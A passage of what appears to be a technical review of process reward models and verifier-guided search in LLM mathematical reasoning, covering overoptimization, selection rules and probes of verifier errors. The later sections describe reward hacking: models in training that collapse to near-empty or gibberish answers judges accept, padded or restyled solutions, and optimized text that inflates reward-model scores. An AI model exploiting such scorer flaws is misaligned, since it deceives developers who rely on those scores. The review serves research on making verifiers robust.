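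Greedy search keeps only the highest-scoring candidate at each step, whereas greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, however short. Best-first search reached a finished answer only 52.7% of the time, which explains most of its poor result. This was probably because short partial solutions kept outscoring longer ones, so the search spent its budget starting new solutions. A version that favored longer partial solutions improved the result only slightly, to 48.1%.

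The differences between best-of-8, beam search and MCTS were not statistically significant. The average for MCTS also depends heavily on one set of multiple-choice science questions, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. Tree search was therefore not generally less accurate than best-of-8, but it used far more compute.

MCTS may have helped on the hardest problems. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult American school competition with 30 questions a year, MCTS solved 15 questions and best-of-8 solved nine. This fits Snell and colleagues' finding that search helps more on harder questions. But the six-question difference could be due to chance, and MCTS generated about 11 times as much text overall.

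Raising the number of candidates per step in greedy search from six to 20 tripled the computation but left accuracy about the same, which is a plateau rather than overoptimization. At least one of the eight independent solutions was right for 79.8% of problems, so better selection could have added up to seven points.

### Scores far from the end of a solution

Cinquin and colleagues also measured how well the PRM's scores predicted whether the final answer would be right. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps from the end. The scores were more reliable on GSM8K and MATH, whose problems the PRM had trained on, than on the other sets. This difference disappeared about 30 steps from the end, where the correlation was low for both groups.

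They conclude that the PRM has not learned which early steps deserve credit for a right answer. But some of the decline is unavoidable because the outcome is less settled early on. Suppose half of the partial solutions at some early step succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%. Even a perfect estimate of these chances would have a correlation of only 0.22 with the results. The correlation ten steps from the end is also measured only on long solutions, which tend to come from harder problems. The lower correlation therefore shows that early scores predict the outcome only weakly, but it does not show how much a better PRM could improve them.

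The search results give some support to the view that the PRM's early scores are worse than they need to be. Greedy search, which relies entirely on the step scores, was significantly less accurate than best-of-8, though only by about a point. MCTS had the best average rank of the tree searches. This version of MCTS completed each new partial solution and used only the PRM's scores for finished solutions.

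Yu and colleagues tried a similar idea in beam search. They completed each partial solution once and had the same verifier score the finished version. Selecting by that score alone, rather than by a direct score of the partial solution, raised the rate at which the search kept a workable partial solution by 1.7 to 6.0 points. But nearly random selection raised that rate by a similar amount or more, so the gain may have come from added variety rather than from better scores.

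*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) used a PRM to discard weak candidates before they had finished the current step. With a 7-billion-parameter PRM, this cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with no loss of accuracy. The result shows that a score taken partway through a step can replace one taken slightly later, but not that either score predicts the result of a long solution.

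### What process reward models learn from their labels

The way PRMs are trained may partly explain why they are weak guides. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team trained PRMs on three kinds of step labels. They tested each PRM on best-of-8 accuracy across seven problem sets and on ProcessBench, which measures whether a PRM can identify the first wrong step in a solution. A PRM scores high on ProcessBench only if it both finds the errors in flawed solutions and accepts correct ones.

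| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRMs rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The best-of-8 results are so close that their order could be due to chance, but the differences in error-finding are large. None of these PRMs beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

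Labels from sampled continuations can reward a wrong step if the model still reaches the right answer. The team found that models often reach right answers by flawed reasoning, especially on hard problems. It tested PRMs from other developers and its own earlier versions on such solutions, and they found the wrong step only 4% to 38% of the time on average. Several of these PRMs also gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions, which suggests they were mostly scoring the answer.

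Good best-of-n results are weak evidence that a process reward model (PRM) can guide a step-by-step search. A PRM whose scores depend mostly on the final answer can work well in best-of-n, where every candidate is a complete solution. But a step-by-step search uses the PRM to rank partial solutions, which don't have an answer yet.

To improve the labels, the team kept only solutions for which the sampled continuations and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. Its final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a larger set filtered in the same way, reached 67.6% in best-of-8 and 73.5 in error-finding, the best results among PRMs of its size. Cinquin and colleagues used this PRM, so the choice of an unusually weak PRM does not explain their results.

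Judging individual steps accurately may still not be enough, because a step can be correct without helping to reach a solution. The Qwen team suggests that estimates of future success may suit search better, but these are usually trained on sampled continuations, the method that gave the worst results at finding errors. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) addresses one cause of noise in this method: a label based on a few continuations is only a rough estimate. Its PRM outputs both a score and an estimate of how reliable that score is, and the search uses both to decide when to stop and which uncertain partial solution to continue.

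### Verifiers that reason before scoring

The PRMs described so far score a partial solution directly. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained one that first writes out a check of each step. To train it, they generated checks with an existing reasoning model and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched human labels, covering about 8,000 steps. For comparison, they trained an ordinary PRM from the same base model on about 712,000 labeled steps.

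In beam search on 100 MATH problems, with a 3-billion-parameter generator and 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers, the reasoning verifier was about five points more accurate. Averaging four independent checks of each step added more than another five points. Extra computation can therefore improve verification too, whereas an ordinary PRM uses a fixed amount of computation per score.

Both verifiers had trained only on mathematics, but the reasoning verifier also did better on other subjects. When they chose among solutions to 86 graduate-level physics questions, the ordinary PRM's accuracy dropped substantially at 32 samples, and the reasoning verifier finished eight points ahead. The drop looks like overoptimization, but the eight-point gap is only about seven questions.

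Khalifa and colleagues describe two remaining faults in the verifier that could affect search. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank candidates that all look good. It is also more likely to label a step wrong if it has already labeled an earlier one wrong. In a beam search, mislabeling one correct step could then lower the score of every continuation of a sound partial solution.

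The verifier in *GenPRM* (2025) reasons about a step, writes and runs code to test it, and uses the result when judging the step. This should help most with calculations, since code can check a step's arithmetic more easily than whether the approach will work.

Large reasoning models are also better at finding errors. In the Qwen team's tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 without special training as a verifier, while the team's own PRMs scored 73.5 at 7 billion parameters and 78.3 at 72 billion. A verifier that finds errors better should make search more reliable, but the experiments here do not show that it makes search better than best-of-n. Khalifa and colleagues used different generators for the two methods, so their results can't show which method is better.

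### How far the 7-billion-parameter results carry over

Most of the negative results come from generators and PRMs with about 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model but normal for a PRM. *ReProbe* (2025) reports that PRMs typically have between 1.5 and 8 billion. Yu and colleagues did not vary the size of their verifiers and say that larger ones might reduce the failures. They also found missing and noisy labels in the public data they used for their PRM, which may be why the PRM did worse than their value model.

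*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* gives the most direct evidence on how PRM size affects search. With eight candidates per step, greedy search averaged 63.5% with the 7-billion-parameter PRM and 66.6% with the 72-billion-parameter one. The larger PRM made greedy search about as good as best-of-8 with a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model, which reached 66.5%.

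Verifiers also need to improve as generators do. When the team's 7-billion-parameter PRM chose among eight solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model, it scored 69.9%, slightly below the 70.2% from a majority vote. The 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 70.7%. Better generators alone would probably not fix the problem, and they could make an existing PRM less useful.

Step-by-step selection has worked well in some tasks outside mathematics. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applied it to agents, which complete tasks through a series of actions. As the number of candidate actions per step rose from one to nine, the success rate rose steadily from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a set of customer-service tasks, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. An agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next, which may make its steps easier to judge than those in a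 long calculation. Nine candidates per step is also a small search, and the declines in other experiments appeared in larger ones.

Search performance depends on the rule for selecting partial solutions as well as on the verifier. Joo and Klabjan improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average, without retraining the PRM, by favoring high-scoring partial solutions that differ from one another.

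The mathematics studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their exact percentages are not estimates for current systems. Pruning is irreversible and early steps are hard to judge whatever the model's size, although a better verifier makes fewer harmful mistakes. None of these studies compares step-by-step search with best-of-n at equal compute when a large reasoning model is the verifier. That comparison would best show whether the weakness persists.

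## Mathematical models of the failure, and the selection rules they suggest

In the experiments so far, true scores fell, levelled off or kept rising as search grew. Mathematical models can show which kinds of scoring error lead to each outcome, and several suggest a selection rule that should prevent true scores from falling. Their conclusions depend on assumptions about the scorer's errors, and researchers can rarely check those assumptions for a real verifier.

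### The shapes that best-of-n can produce

Gao and colleagues chose their formula because it fitted their data. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, instead tried to prove which shapes are possible. Rank everything a model might write by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let r(u) be the average true score at that position. The average true score of the answer that best-of-n selects is then

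$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{\,n-1}\,du$$

As n grows, the weight $n\,u^{n-1}$ shifts towards the top of the ranking. The theorem covers best-of-n and other methods that shift weight upwards in a similarly orderly way. Under these methods, f either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The true score can therefore keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

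Steady improvement is one of the four possible outcomes in this result, which Khalaf and colleagues title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". An eventual decline requires the answers the proxy ranks highest to have lower true scores than answers ranked somewhat below them, and this isn't the case for many imperfect scorers. A scorer that rates every answer 0.2 too high still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n picks the same answers as it would with the true score. Wahi (2026) uses this case in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* to show that imperfection alone does not determine the curve.

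Wahi also works through an example with five possible outputs, whose average true score is 0.31 without selection. One scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs. With best-of-n selection, the average true score rises to 0.68 at eight samples and then falls towards 0.10. With a second scorer, which overrates the worst and most common output, the average falls from the start. The outputs and their true scores are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which outputs the scorer overrates.

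The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it allows any bounded true score. The opening section's verifier gives its highest score to the 1% of answers that are wrong but overrated. If one in a hundred of those answers were instead right and scored higher still, best-of-n would be right 93% of the time at six samples, 6% at 400 and 95% at 30,000, so the curve would turn twice. The single turning point does follow if r(u) changes direction no more than once. Without that condition, a measured rise or decline could still reverse at larger n.

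### Tuning or softening the selection

If the curve has one peak, the obvious remedy is to stop increasing n at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to rankings, and solves for the n at which f stops rising. For the verifier in the opening section, the best n is six.

The same algorithm can tune soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates at random, giving a candidate with proxy score s a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$. At λ = 0 the scores have no influence, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With the opening section's verifier and a very large number of samples, soft best-of-n is right 96% of the time at λ = 7 but only 36% at λ = 50. It does well at λ = 7 because the overrated answers score only slightly higher than the right ones and are far rarer.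 Ordinary best-of-n picks an overrated answer whenever the sample contains one, however rare such answers are.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on an artificial failure, using 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true score except among the top-ranked responses, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal covered the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards.

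The second test used small reward models trained on a larger model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong in some runs. Tuning found the peak when the true score rose and then fell. In cases where the proxy disagreed with the true score throughout, the best setting was no selection.

HedgeTune needs true scores for answers near the top of the ranking. A random sample of 100 labeled answers has a 37% chance of containing none of the answers that the opening verifier overrates. Calibrating on a sample that misses them would make more selection always look better. Labeling high-scoring answers, as Lightman and colleagues' annotators did, would reveal the problem sooner. The calibration also applies only to one scorer, one generator and one mix of prompts, so a setting that works on average may be wrong for a particular prompt.

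### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any selection rule can do when the scorer's average error is known but the location of its errors is not. They measure the error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true scores on the model's ordinary output. With scores between 0 and 1 and n large enough, they show that best-of-n falls short of an ideal policy by at most about

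$$\frac{C}{n}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

up to a constant factor. C measures how rarely the model produces the answers that the ideal policy would give. If the model is right with probability p and the ideal policy returns only right answers, in the same proportions as the model, then C is 1/p. The first term shrinks with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make any given answer up to n times as likely as before, including those that the scorer misjudges most.

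The verifier in the opening section has an ε of about 0.14, so the second term reaches 1, the largest possible loss, at about 51 samples. Its actual accuracy with 51 samples is still about 60%. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst arrangement of errors with that average size. Huang and colleagues also prove that for some scorers the loss does grow with $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors, so large samples can do harm, though the proof doesn't show that they usually do.

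The bound is also too loose when the error is constant. A scorer that is 0.2 too high everywhere does no harm, but its ε is 0.2, so its guarantee is poor. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may make their bounds too conservative. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) instead uses the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers the verifier accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this curve.

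Huang and colleagues' remedy makes selection less sensitive to the highest scores. It samples n answers and finds a cut-off c at which the average of max(0, (s − c)/β) is 1, where s is an answer's score. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds c, and returns the first one accepted. A larger β makes the rule more cautious by keeping selection closer to the model's ordinary output, while a small β concentrates it on the highest scores. For a fixed β, the distribution of returned answers approaches a limit as n grows, instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring answer.

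With the opening section's verifier and many samples, this rule is right 70% of the time at β = 1, 97% at 0.1, 89% at 0.01 and 10% at 0.001. Huang and colleagues derive a recommended β of about ε/√C, which is 0.1 here. Setting β this way requires knowing ε and C, which vary from prompt to prompt. A poor guess at β can do nearly as much harm as best-of-n with too many samples, but accuracy eventually stops falling as the number of samples grows.

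With the recommended β, the rule's worst-case loss is of order √C·ε, and no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Best-of-n can't always match it, even with the best n, because its loss can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For ε = 0.001, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, which is ten times ε. The rule's advantage mostly disappears when every answer is either right or wrong, because best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then nearly optimal too.

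The experiments fit that prediction. Huang and colleagues used three sets of questions with right-or-wrong answers, four reward models and 8,192 samples per question. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n made the language model Phi-3-Mini 5.6% less accurate on GSM8K than it was without selection, while the pessimistic rule left accuracy about the same (a 0.9% gain, with an equal margin of error). With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences across the experiments were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the pessimistic rule, because it used the best β for that rule but kept n fixed at 8,192 for best-of-n. A smaller n might have avoided much of the loss.

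### How errors compound over steps

For step-by-step search, Joo and Klabjan call a partial solution viable if some completion of it reaches the right answer. Read literally, this definition makes almost every partial solution viable, since a model can nearly always notice a mistake and start again. The theory makes more sense if "viable" means the model has a realistic chance of finishing correctly.

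Suppose that at some step the search has V viable and W non-viable candidates and keeps only the one that the process reward model (PRM) scores highest. Joo and Klabjan assume that each score has an independent, normally distributed random error, with the same spread for every candidate at that step. Let g be the largest advantage that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before the random errors, in units of their standard deviation. The chance of keeping a non-viable candidate is then at least

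$$\Phi(a)^V\left[1-\Phi(a+g)^W\right]$$

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The first factor is the probability that every viable candidate's error is below a. The second is the probability that at least one non-viable candidate's error is above a + g, which is enough to make up its disadvantage. When both happen, a non-viable candidate wins. This is true for any a, so one can choose the a that gives the highest bound.

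With V = 2, W = 14 and g = 2, the lower bound is largest at a ≈ −0.15. The two factors are then about 0.19 and 0.37, so the search fails at least 7% of the time. If the bound holds at each of ten steps, the chance of failing at some step is at least 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. The true risk in this model can be much higher, because the bound counts only some of the ways to fail. If every viable candidate is exactly two units better than every non-viable one, the failure rate is about 19% per step and 88% over ten steps.

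These figures assume the same candidates and the same g at every step. Joo and Klabjan expect the PRM's errors to shrink as a solution nears its end, which would raise g and lower the risk at later steps.

The model explains the risk of long solutions better than the harm that larger budgets can do. In this example, quadrupling the number of candidates while keeping the same mix, with eight viable and 56 non-viable, lowers the failure rate per step from 19% to about 7%. Joo and Klabjan warn that generating more candidates also creates more chances for an overrated one, but with normally distributed errors, a very high score is strong evidence that a candidate is viable. The decline that Snell and colleagues saw on easy problems as beam search's budget grew therefore needs another explanation, such as errors with heavier tails or errors that many candidates share.

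### Going back on an earlier step

Compounding errors are so damaging partly because the search cannot undo its choices. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) studied a method that can undo them. They aim to sample from a target distribution, such as the model's ordinary output restricted to correct answers, rather than find the highest-scoring answer.

The first example shows how small errors accumulate without backtracking. A model writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. A sampler should therefore choose a and b equally often. Suppose the value function is 10% too high after every a. A sampler that weights each next letter by its estimated value then picks a 52.4% of the time. In a string of 100 letters, that adds about two extra a's, which is hard to notice. In 2,500 letters, it adds about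 60, which is more than two standard deviations. Every string is still acceptable, but the strings are less varied than they should be.

The VGB algorithm can erase its latest step. It weights each possible next step by the model's probability times the estimated value after that step, and weights going back by the estimated value of the current partial solution. Overestimating a partial solution's value therefore raises the weight on entering it and the weight on going back from it by the same factor. In the long run, errors in the values of partial solutions affect how long the algorithm takes but not how often it produces each finished answer.

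This guarantee requires every value estimate to be within a fixed factor of the true value, so a PRM that scores a sound partial solution near zero can break the guarantee. The score of the finished answer must also be exact. With a learned final score, VGB cannot reach the target distribution exactly, but it still keeps errors from compounding under a weaker condition on the average error.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that low average error, by some natural measures, is not enough for any efficient algorithm to guarantee useful results. One of these measures averages over the model's ordinary output, so good average accuracy on held-out solutions is not enough to show that a PRM is safe to search with.

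Backtracking is also slow, since VGB's running time grows with roughly the cube of the answer's length, or the square in an improved version. In experiments with balanced brackets and short Python test cases, VGB generally came closer to the intended distribution than simpler samplers did, but it usually used more computation. These tasks are much simpler than the mathematics problems on which PRM-guided search has failed.

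### Errors that similar candidates share

Keeping several candidates at each step is a more common safeguard. A search that keeps w candidates loses every viable one only if at least w non-viable candidates outrank all the viable ones. In the example with two viable and 14 non-viable candidates, Joo and Klabjan's bound drops from 7% to about 0.5% per step when the search keeps four candidates instead of one.

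The protection depends on independent errors, which are unlikely among partial solutions that grew from the same start. The table gives the exact chance of losing both viable candidates when each is two units better than the 14 non-viable ones, first with independent errors and then with all the non-viable candidates sharing a single error.

| Errors of the non-viable candidates | Search keeps one | Search keeps four |
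|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 1.5% |
| Identical | 2.3% | 2.3% |

When the 14 nonviable candidates share the same error, a search that keeps only one candidate is less likely to fail, because there is one chance of a large error instead of 14. But keeping four candidates then doesn't help, since either all 14 outrank the viable candidates or none do. Errors that persist from one step to the next would also make the risks at the ten steps less independent, so the 52% figure doesn't apply in that case.

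Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that the independent-error model leaves this out, and they designed their remedy, maximin search, for shared errors. It keeps a set of m partial solutions chosen to make

$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}}$$

as large as possible, with both sums running over the set. The $s_i$ are PRM scores, and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two partial solutions, from near 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. The theory assumes that similar partial solutions have similar errors and that B limits how large the errors can be. The second term is then the largest total error that the set could have, so the whole expression is a guaranteed minimum for the set's total true score.

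Suppose the search can keep two of three candidates. Two are nearly identical and score 0.95 and 0.94, and the third is unrelated and scores 0.80. With B = 0.5, the similar pair gets 1.89 − 1.00 = 0.89, and the pair scoring 0.95 and 0.80 gets 1.75 − 0.71 = 1.04, so maximin keeps the unrelated candidate instead of the one scoring 0.94. With B = 0.1, it keeps the similar pair. Maximin can therefore keep a good alternative in the search, but it doesn't help choose between the finished answers, because when there is room for only one candidate, the penalty is the same for all of them and the highest score wins.

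Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search with two small generators and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM on GSM8K, MATH and two years of the AIME competition, with budgets of 16 and 64. It had the highest accuracy in 10 of the 16 combinations of generator, benchmark and budget, and tied for the highest in four others. They report an average relative improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided search, but the accuracies in their results table give smaller averages, from about 3% to 28% depending on the generator and budget.

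Much of the average gain comes from AIME, which has small problem sets. In one case accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%. That is a relative gain of 88%, but it amounts to only about two more solved problems. On GSM8K and MATH, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +4.4 percentage points. Maximin search added under 1% to the running time, so even a modest gain may be worthwhile.

Setting B properly requires a sample of partial solutions with true scores. Joo and Klabjan didn't have one, so they based B on how much the PRM's scores varied within a solution. This makes the method practical but gives up the guarantee, because a PRM whose scores are steady but wrong would get a small B. On 100 MATH problems, accuracy ranged from 71% to 78% with fixed values of B and was 79% with their adaptive rule.

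They also checked robustness by adding random noise to the PRM's scores. At one noise level, ordinary PRM-guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while maximin search lost 1.4%. But they added the noise independently to each score, so the experiment does not test the shared errors that the method is meant to handle. A direct test would give groups of similar partial solutions the same false bonus and measure how often each method kept a viable alternative.

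### Combining several scorers

Another way to guard against one scorer's errors is to use several scorers. Wahi describes a conservative selector that prefers a candidate all the scorers rate well to one that a single scorer rates exceptionally highly. Suppose a second scorer has the same error rates as the opening section's verifier but overrates wrong answers independently of it. If best-of-n ranks answers by the lower of the two scores, a wrong answer ranks too high only when both scorers overrate it. This happens for 0.02% of answers, compared with 1% for a single scorer. At 400 samples, the selected answer is right 92% of the time instead of 2%. By 10,000 samples, accuracy has fallen to 14%, so the second scorer delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. If both scorers overrate the same answers, the second makes no difference.

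Real judges share many of their errors. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a third of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. The paper also shows that, with many samples, a majority vote among judges makes accepted answers less reliable than a single judge would exactly when it increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

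For example, suppose half of all answers are right and each judge accepts any right answer 90% of the time. One in five wrong answers is convincing enough to fool each judge 60% of the time, and the rest fool nobody. A single judge accepts 12% of wrong answers, and 88% of the answers it accepts are right. A large panel voting by majority accepts nearly all the right answers but also nearly all the convincing wrong ones, so only 83% of the answers it accepts are right.

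If every wrong answer instead had the same 12% chance of fooling each judge, independently of the other judges, a large panel would reject nearly all of them. The individual judges have the same error rates in both cases, so we can't tell from those rates whether a panel will help. Finding out requires a labeled sample in which several judges score the same answers. When *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested real judges this way, voting met the condition for doing harm on MATH but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

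## Probes and case reports: what the exploited errors look like

To choose a safe selection rule, we need some idea of which answers a verifier overrates. The evidence comes from probes and case reports. In a probe, researchers give a verifier inputs that deserve a low score, or edit a solution and check whether its score changes when it should. In a case report, developers describe an exploit that a search found by itself. A probe can prove that an error exists, but a search may never reach that error.

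### Judges that accept near-empty answers

Many developers use a language model as a judge, which reads a question, a response and a reference answer and decides whether the response is correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run that collapsed with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. The responses of the model being trained shrank to a few words that introduced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept marking them correct even though it had the reference answer.

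Zhao and colleagues then tested 12 judges on questions from five benchmarks, using ten responses of this kind, some of them only a punctuation mark. None of these responses answers a question, so every acceptance is an error. The table shows results for nine of the judges.

| Judge | Average false-acceptance rate | Highest rate for any response and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
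| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, a specialized judge | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, a specialized judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B, retrained on near-empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Tests on ordinary responses did little to show which models would accept near-empty answers. Qwen2.5 72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but it accepted near-empty answers more than four times as often.

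These rates depend on the prompt as well as the judge. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, leaving only the response and reference answer, Qwen2.5 72B's rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's overall rate to 50.9%, but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

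*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower rates for the same 72B model, which accepted at most 1.3% of the nonsense answers in any of the six classes the paper highlights. Differences in prompts and questions may also explain these lower rates.

Some learned verifiers make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. This is usually the safer error for best-of-n, as in the opening section's worked example.

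### What retraining changed

Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM on the 160,000 examples used for Multi-sub RM, plus 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, labeled as wrong. They kept the ten test responses out of this data, so the near-zero rate shows that the training generalized to new phrases. Agreement with human graders remained high, at 0.90. But Multi-sub RM, which started from the same Qwen2.5 7B model, had already reached 1.1% without the added sentences, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a judge. The test also used a fixed list of responses, so it doesn't show whether Master-RM would resist new attacks trained against it. Retrained Go engines did well against known attacks but were vulnerable to newly trained ones.

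*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that hardening a judge cut false acceptances during later training by 94%, and that the remaining examples were coherent but wrong solutions. Errors like these are harder to notice than an empty response.

Retraining can also make a verifier easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On a fixed test, 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%, and it accepted 62% of the right answers, up from 49%. They then used it to train another model. After about 450 iterations, the verifier's scores jumped while GPT-4o's grades for the same model fell. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text.

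The original verifier caused no such collapse, even though it accepted 23.6% of symbol-only answers in a probe, not far below the fine-tuned version's 29.5%. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover this flaw. A training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound. GPT-4o is also an imperfect judge here, since Zhao and colleagues found that it accepts some near-empty answers.

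The verifier xVerify was much harder to fool. It gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and its larger version accepted at most 1.1% of nonsense answers in the highlighted classes. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a model against it, the verifier's scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They suggest that a response can manipulate a verifier by steering its written reasoning. But Khalifa and colleagues' verifier did better in search because it reasoned before scoring, so the better design may depend on whether the main danger is subtle mistakes or manipulation.

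### Logic and style in process reward models

A near-empty solution can also get a high score from a process reward model (PRM), since it contains no wrong steps. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on AIME competition problems, with scores from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM as the only reward. Each solution's score was its lowest step score. The model soon responded to every problem with the same sentence, which said it would solve the problem. Its score reached 1.0 while its accuracy fell to zero. A search could avoid this particular failure by requiring a final answer.

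With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the model instead learned to write elaborate wrong solutions. Its score climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest can't have come mainly from correct answers, because there were so few. The experiment shows that the PRM gave undeserved scores, but it couldn't show much loss of accuracy, because the untrained model could already solve almost none of these problems.

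Tiwari and colleagues also edited existing solutions and their questions. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
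| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

On average, both PRMs' scores barely changed when the wording changed but shifted sharply when the numbers did. This doesn't support a claim as strong as the paper's conclusion that PRMs detect fluent writing rather than check reasoning. The PRMs had more specific weaknesses. Skywork's PRM often missed a false assumption, and both PRMs penalized an unrelated question less than the right question with different numbers.

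Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found a similar pattern across several reward models. Removing the problem statement barely changed the scores, but altering numbers or breaking the flow of reasoning changed them a lot. Such a reward model might overrate a coherent solution to the wrong problem.

Padding is another weakness. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions, using edits that left correctness unchanged. Adding redundant steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Math-Shepherd, another PRM, was more sensitive to step order. Reordering the steps raised its score by more than 10% in 32.8% of solutions, and the correlation between its scores and correctness fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

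Part of the padding effect is arithmetic. If a solution's score is the average of its k step scores, adding m steps changes it by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the original average and $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ is the average for the added steps. Suppose eight steps average 0.6 and the search adds four restatements that score 0.9 each. The solution's score rises to 0.7, though it proves nothing more. Scoring by the lowest step removes this incentive, as long as the added steps don't change the scores of the others. Padding misleads a search only if it helps wrong solutions more than right ones, so the drop in correlation is more worrying than the higher scores.

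Some errors appear only when an optimizer searches for them. Tiwari and colleagues used access to the PRMs' internals to find text that raises the scores of flawed solutions. On eight new solutions, this text raised the average score from Skywork's smaller PRM from 0.31 to 0.92. The average from Skywork's larger PRM rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell slightly. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that even a reward model ranked first on a standard benchmark can score meaningless text above good reference answers. Best-of-n would rarely encounter such text because it samples from a model's ordinary output, but the training run in *From Accuracy to Robustness* did produce gibberish.

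### AlphaEvolve and its numerical checkers

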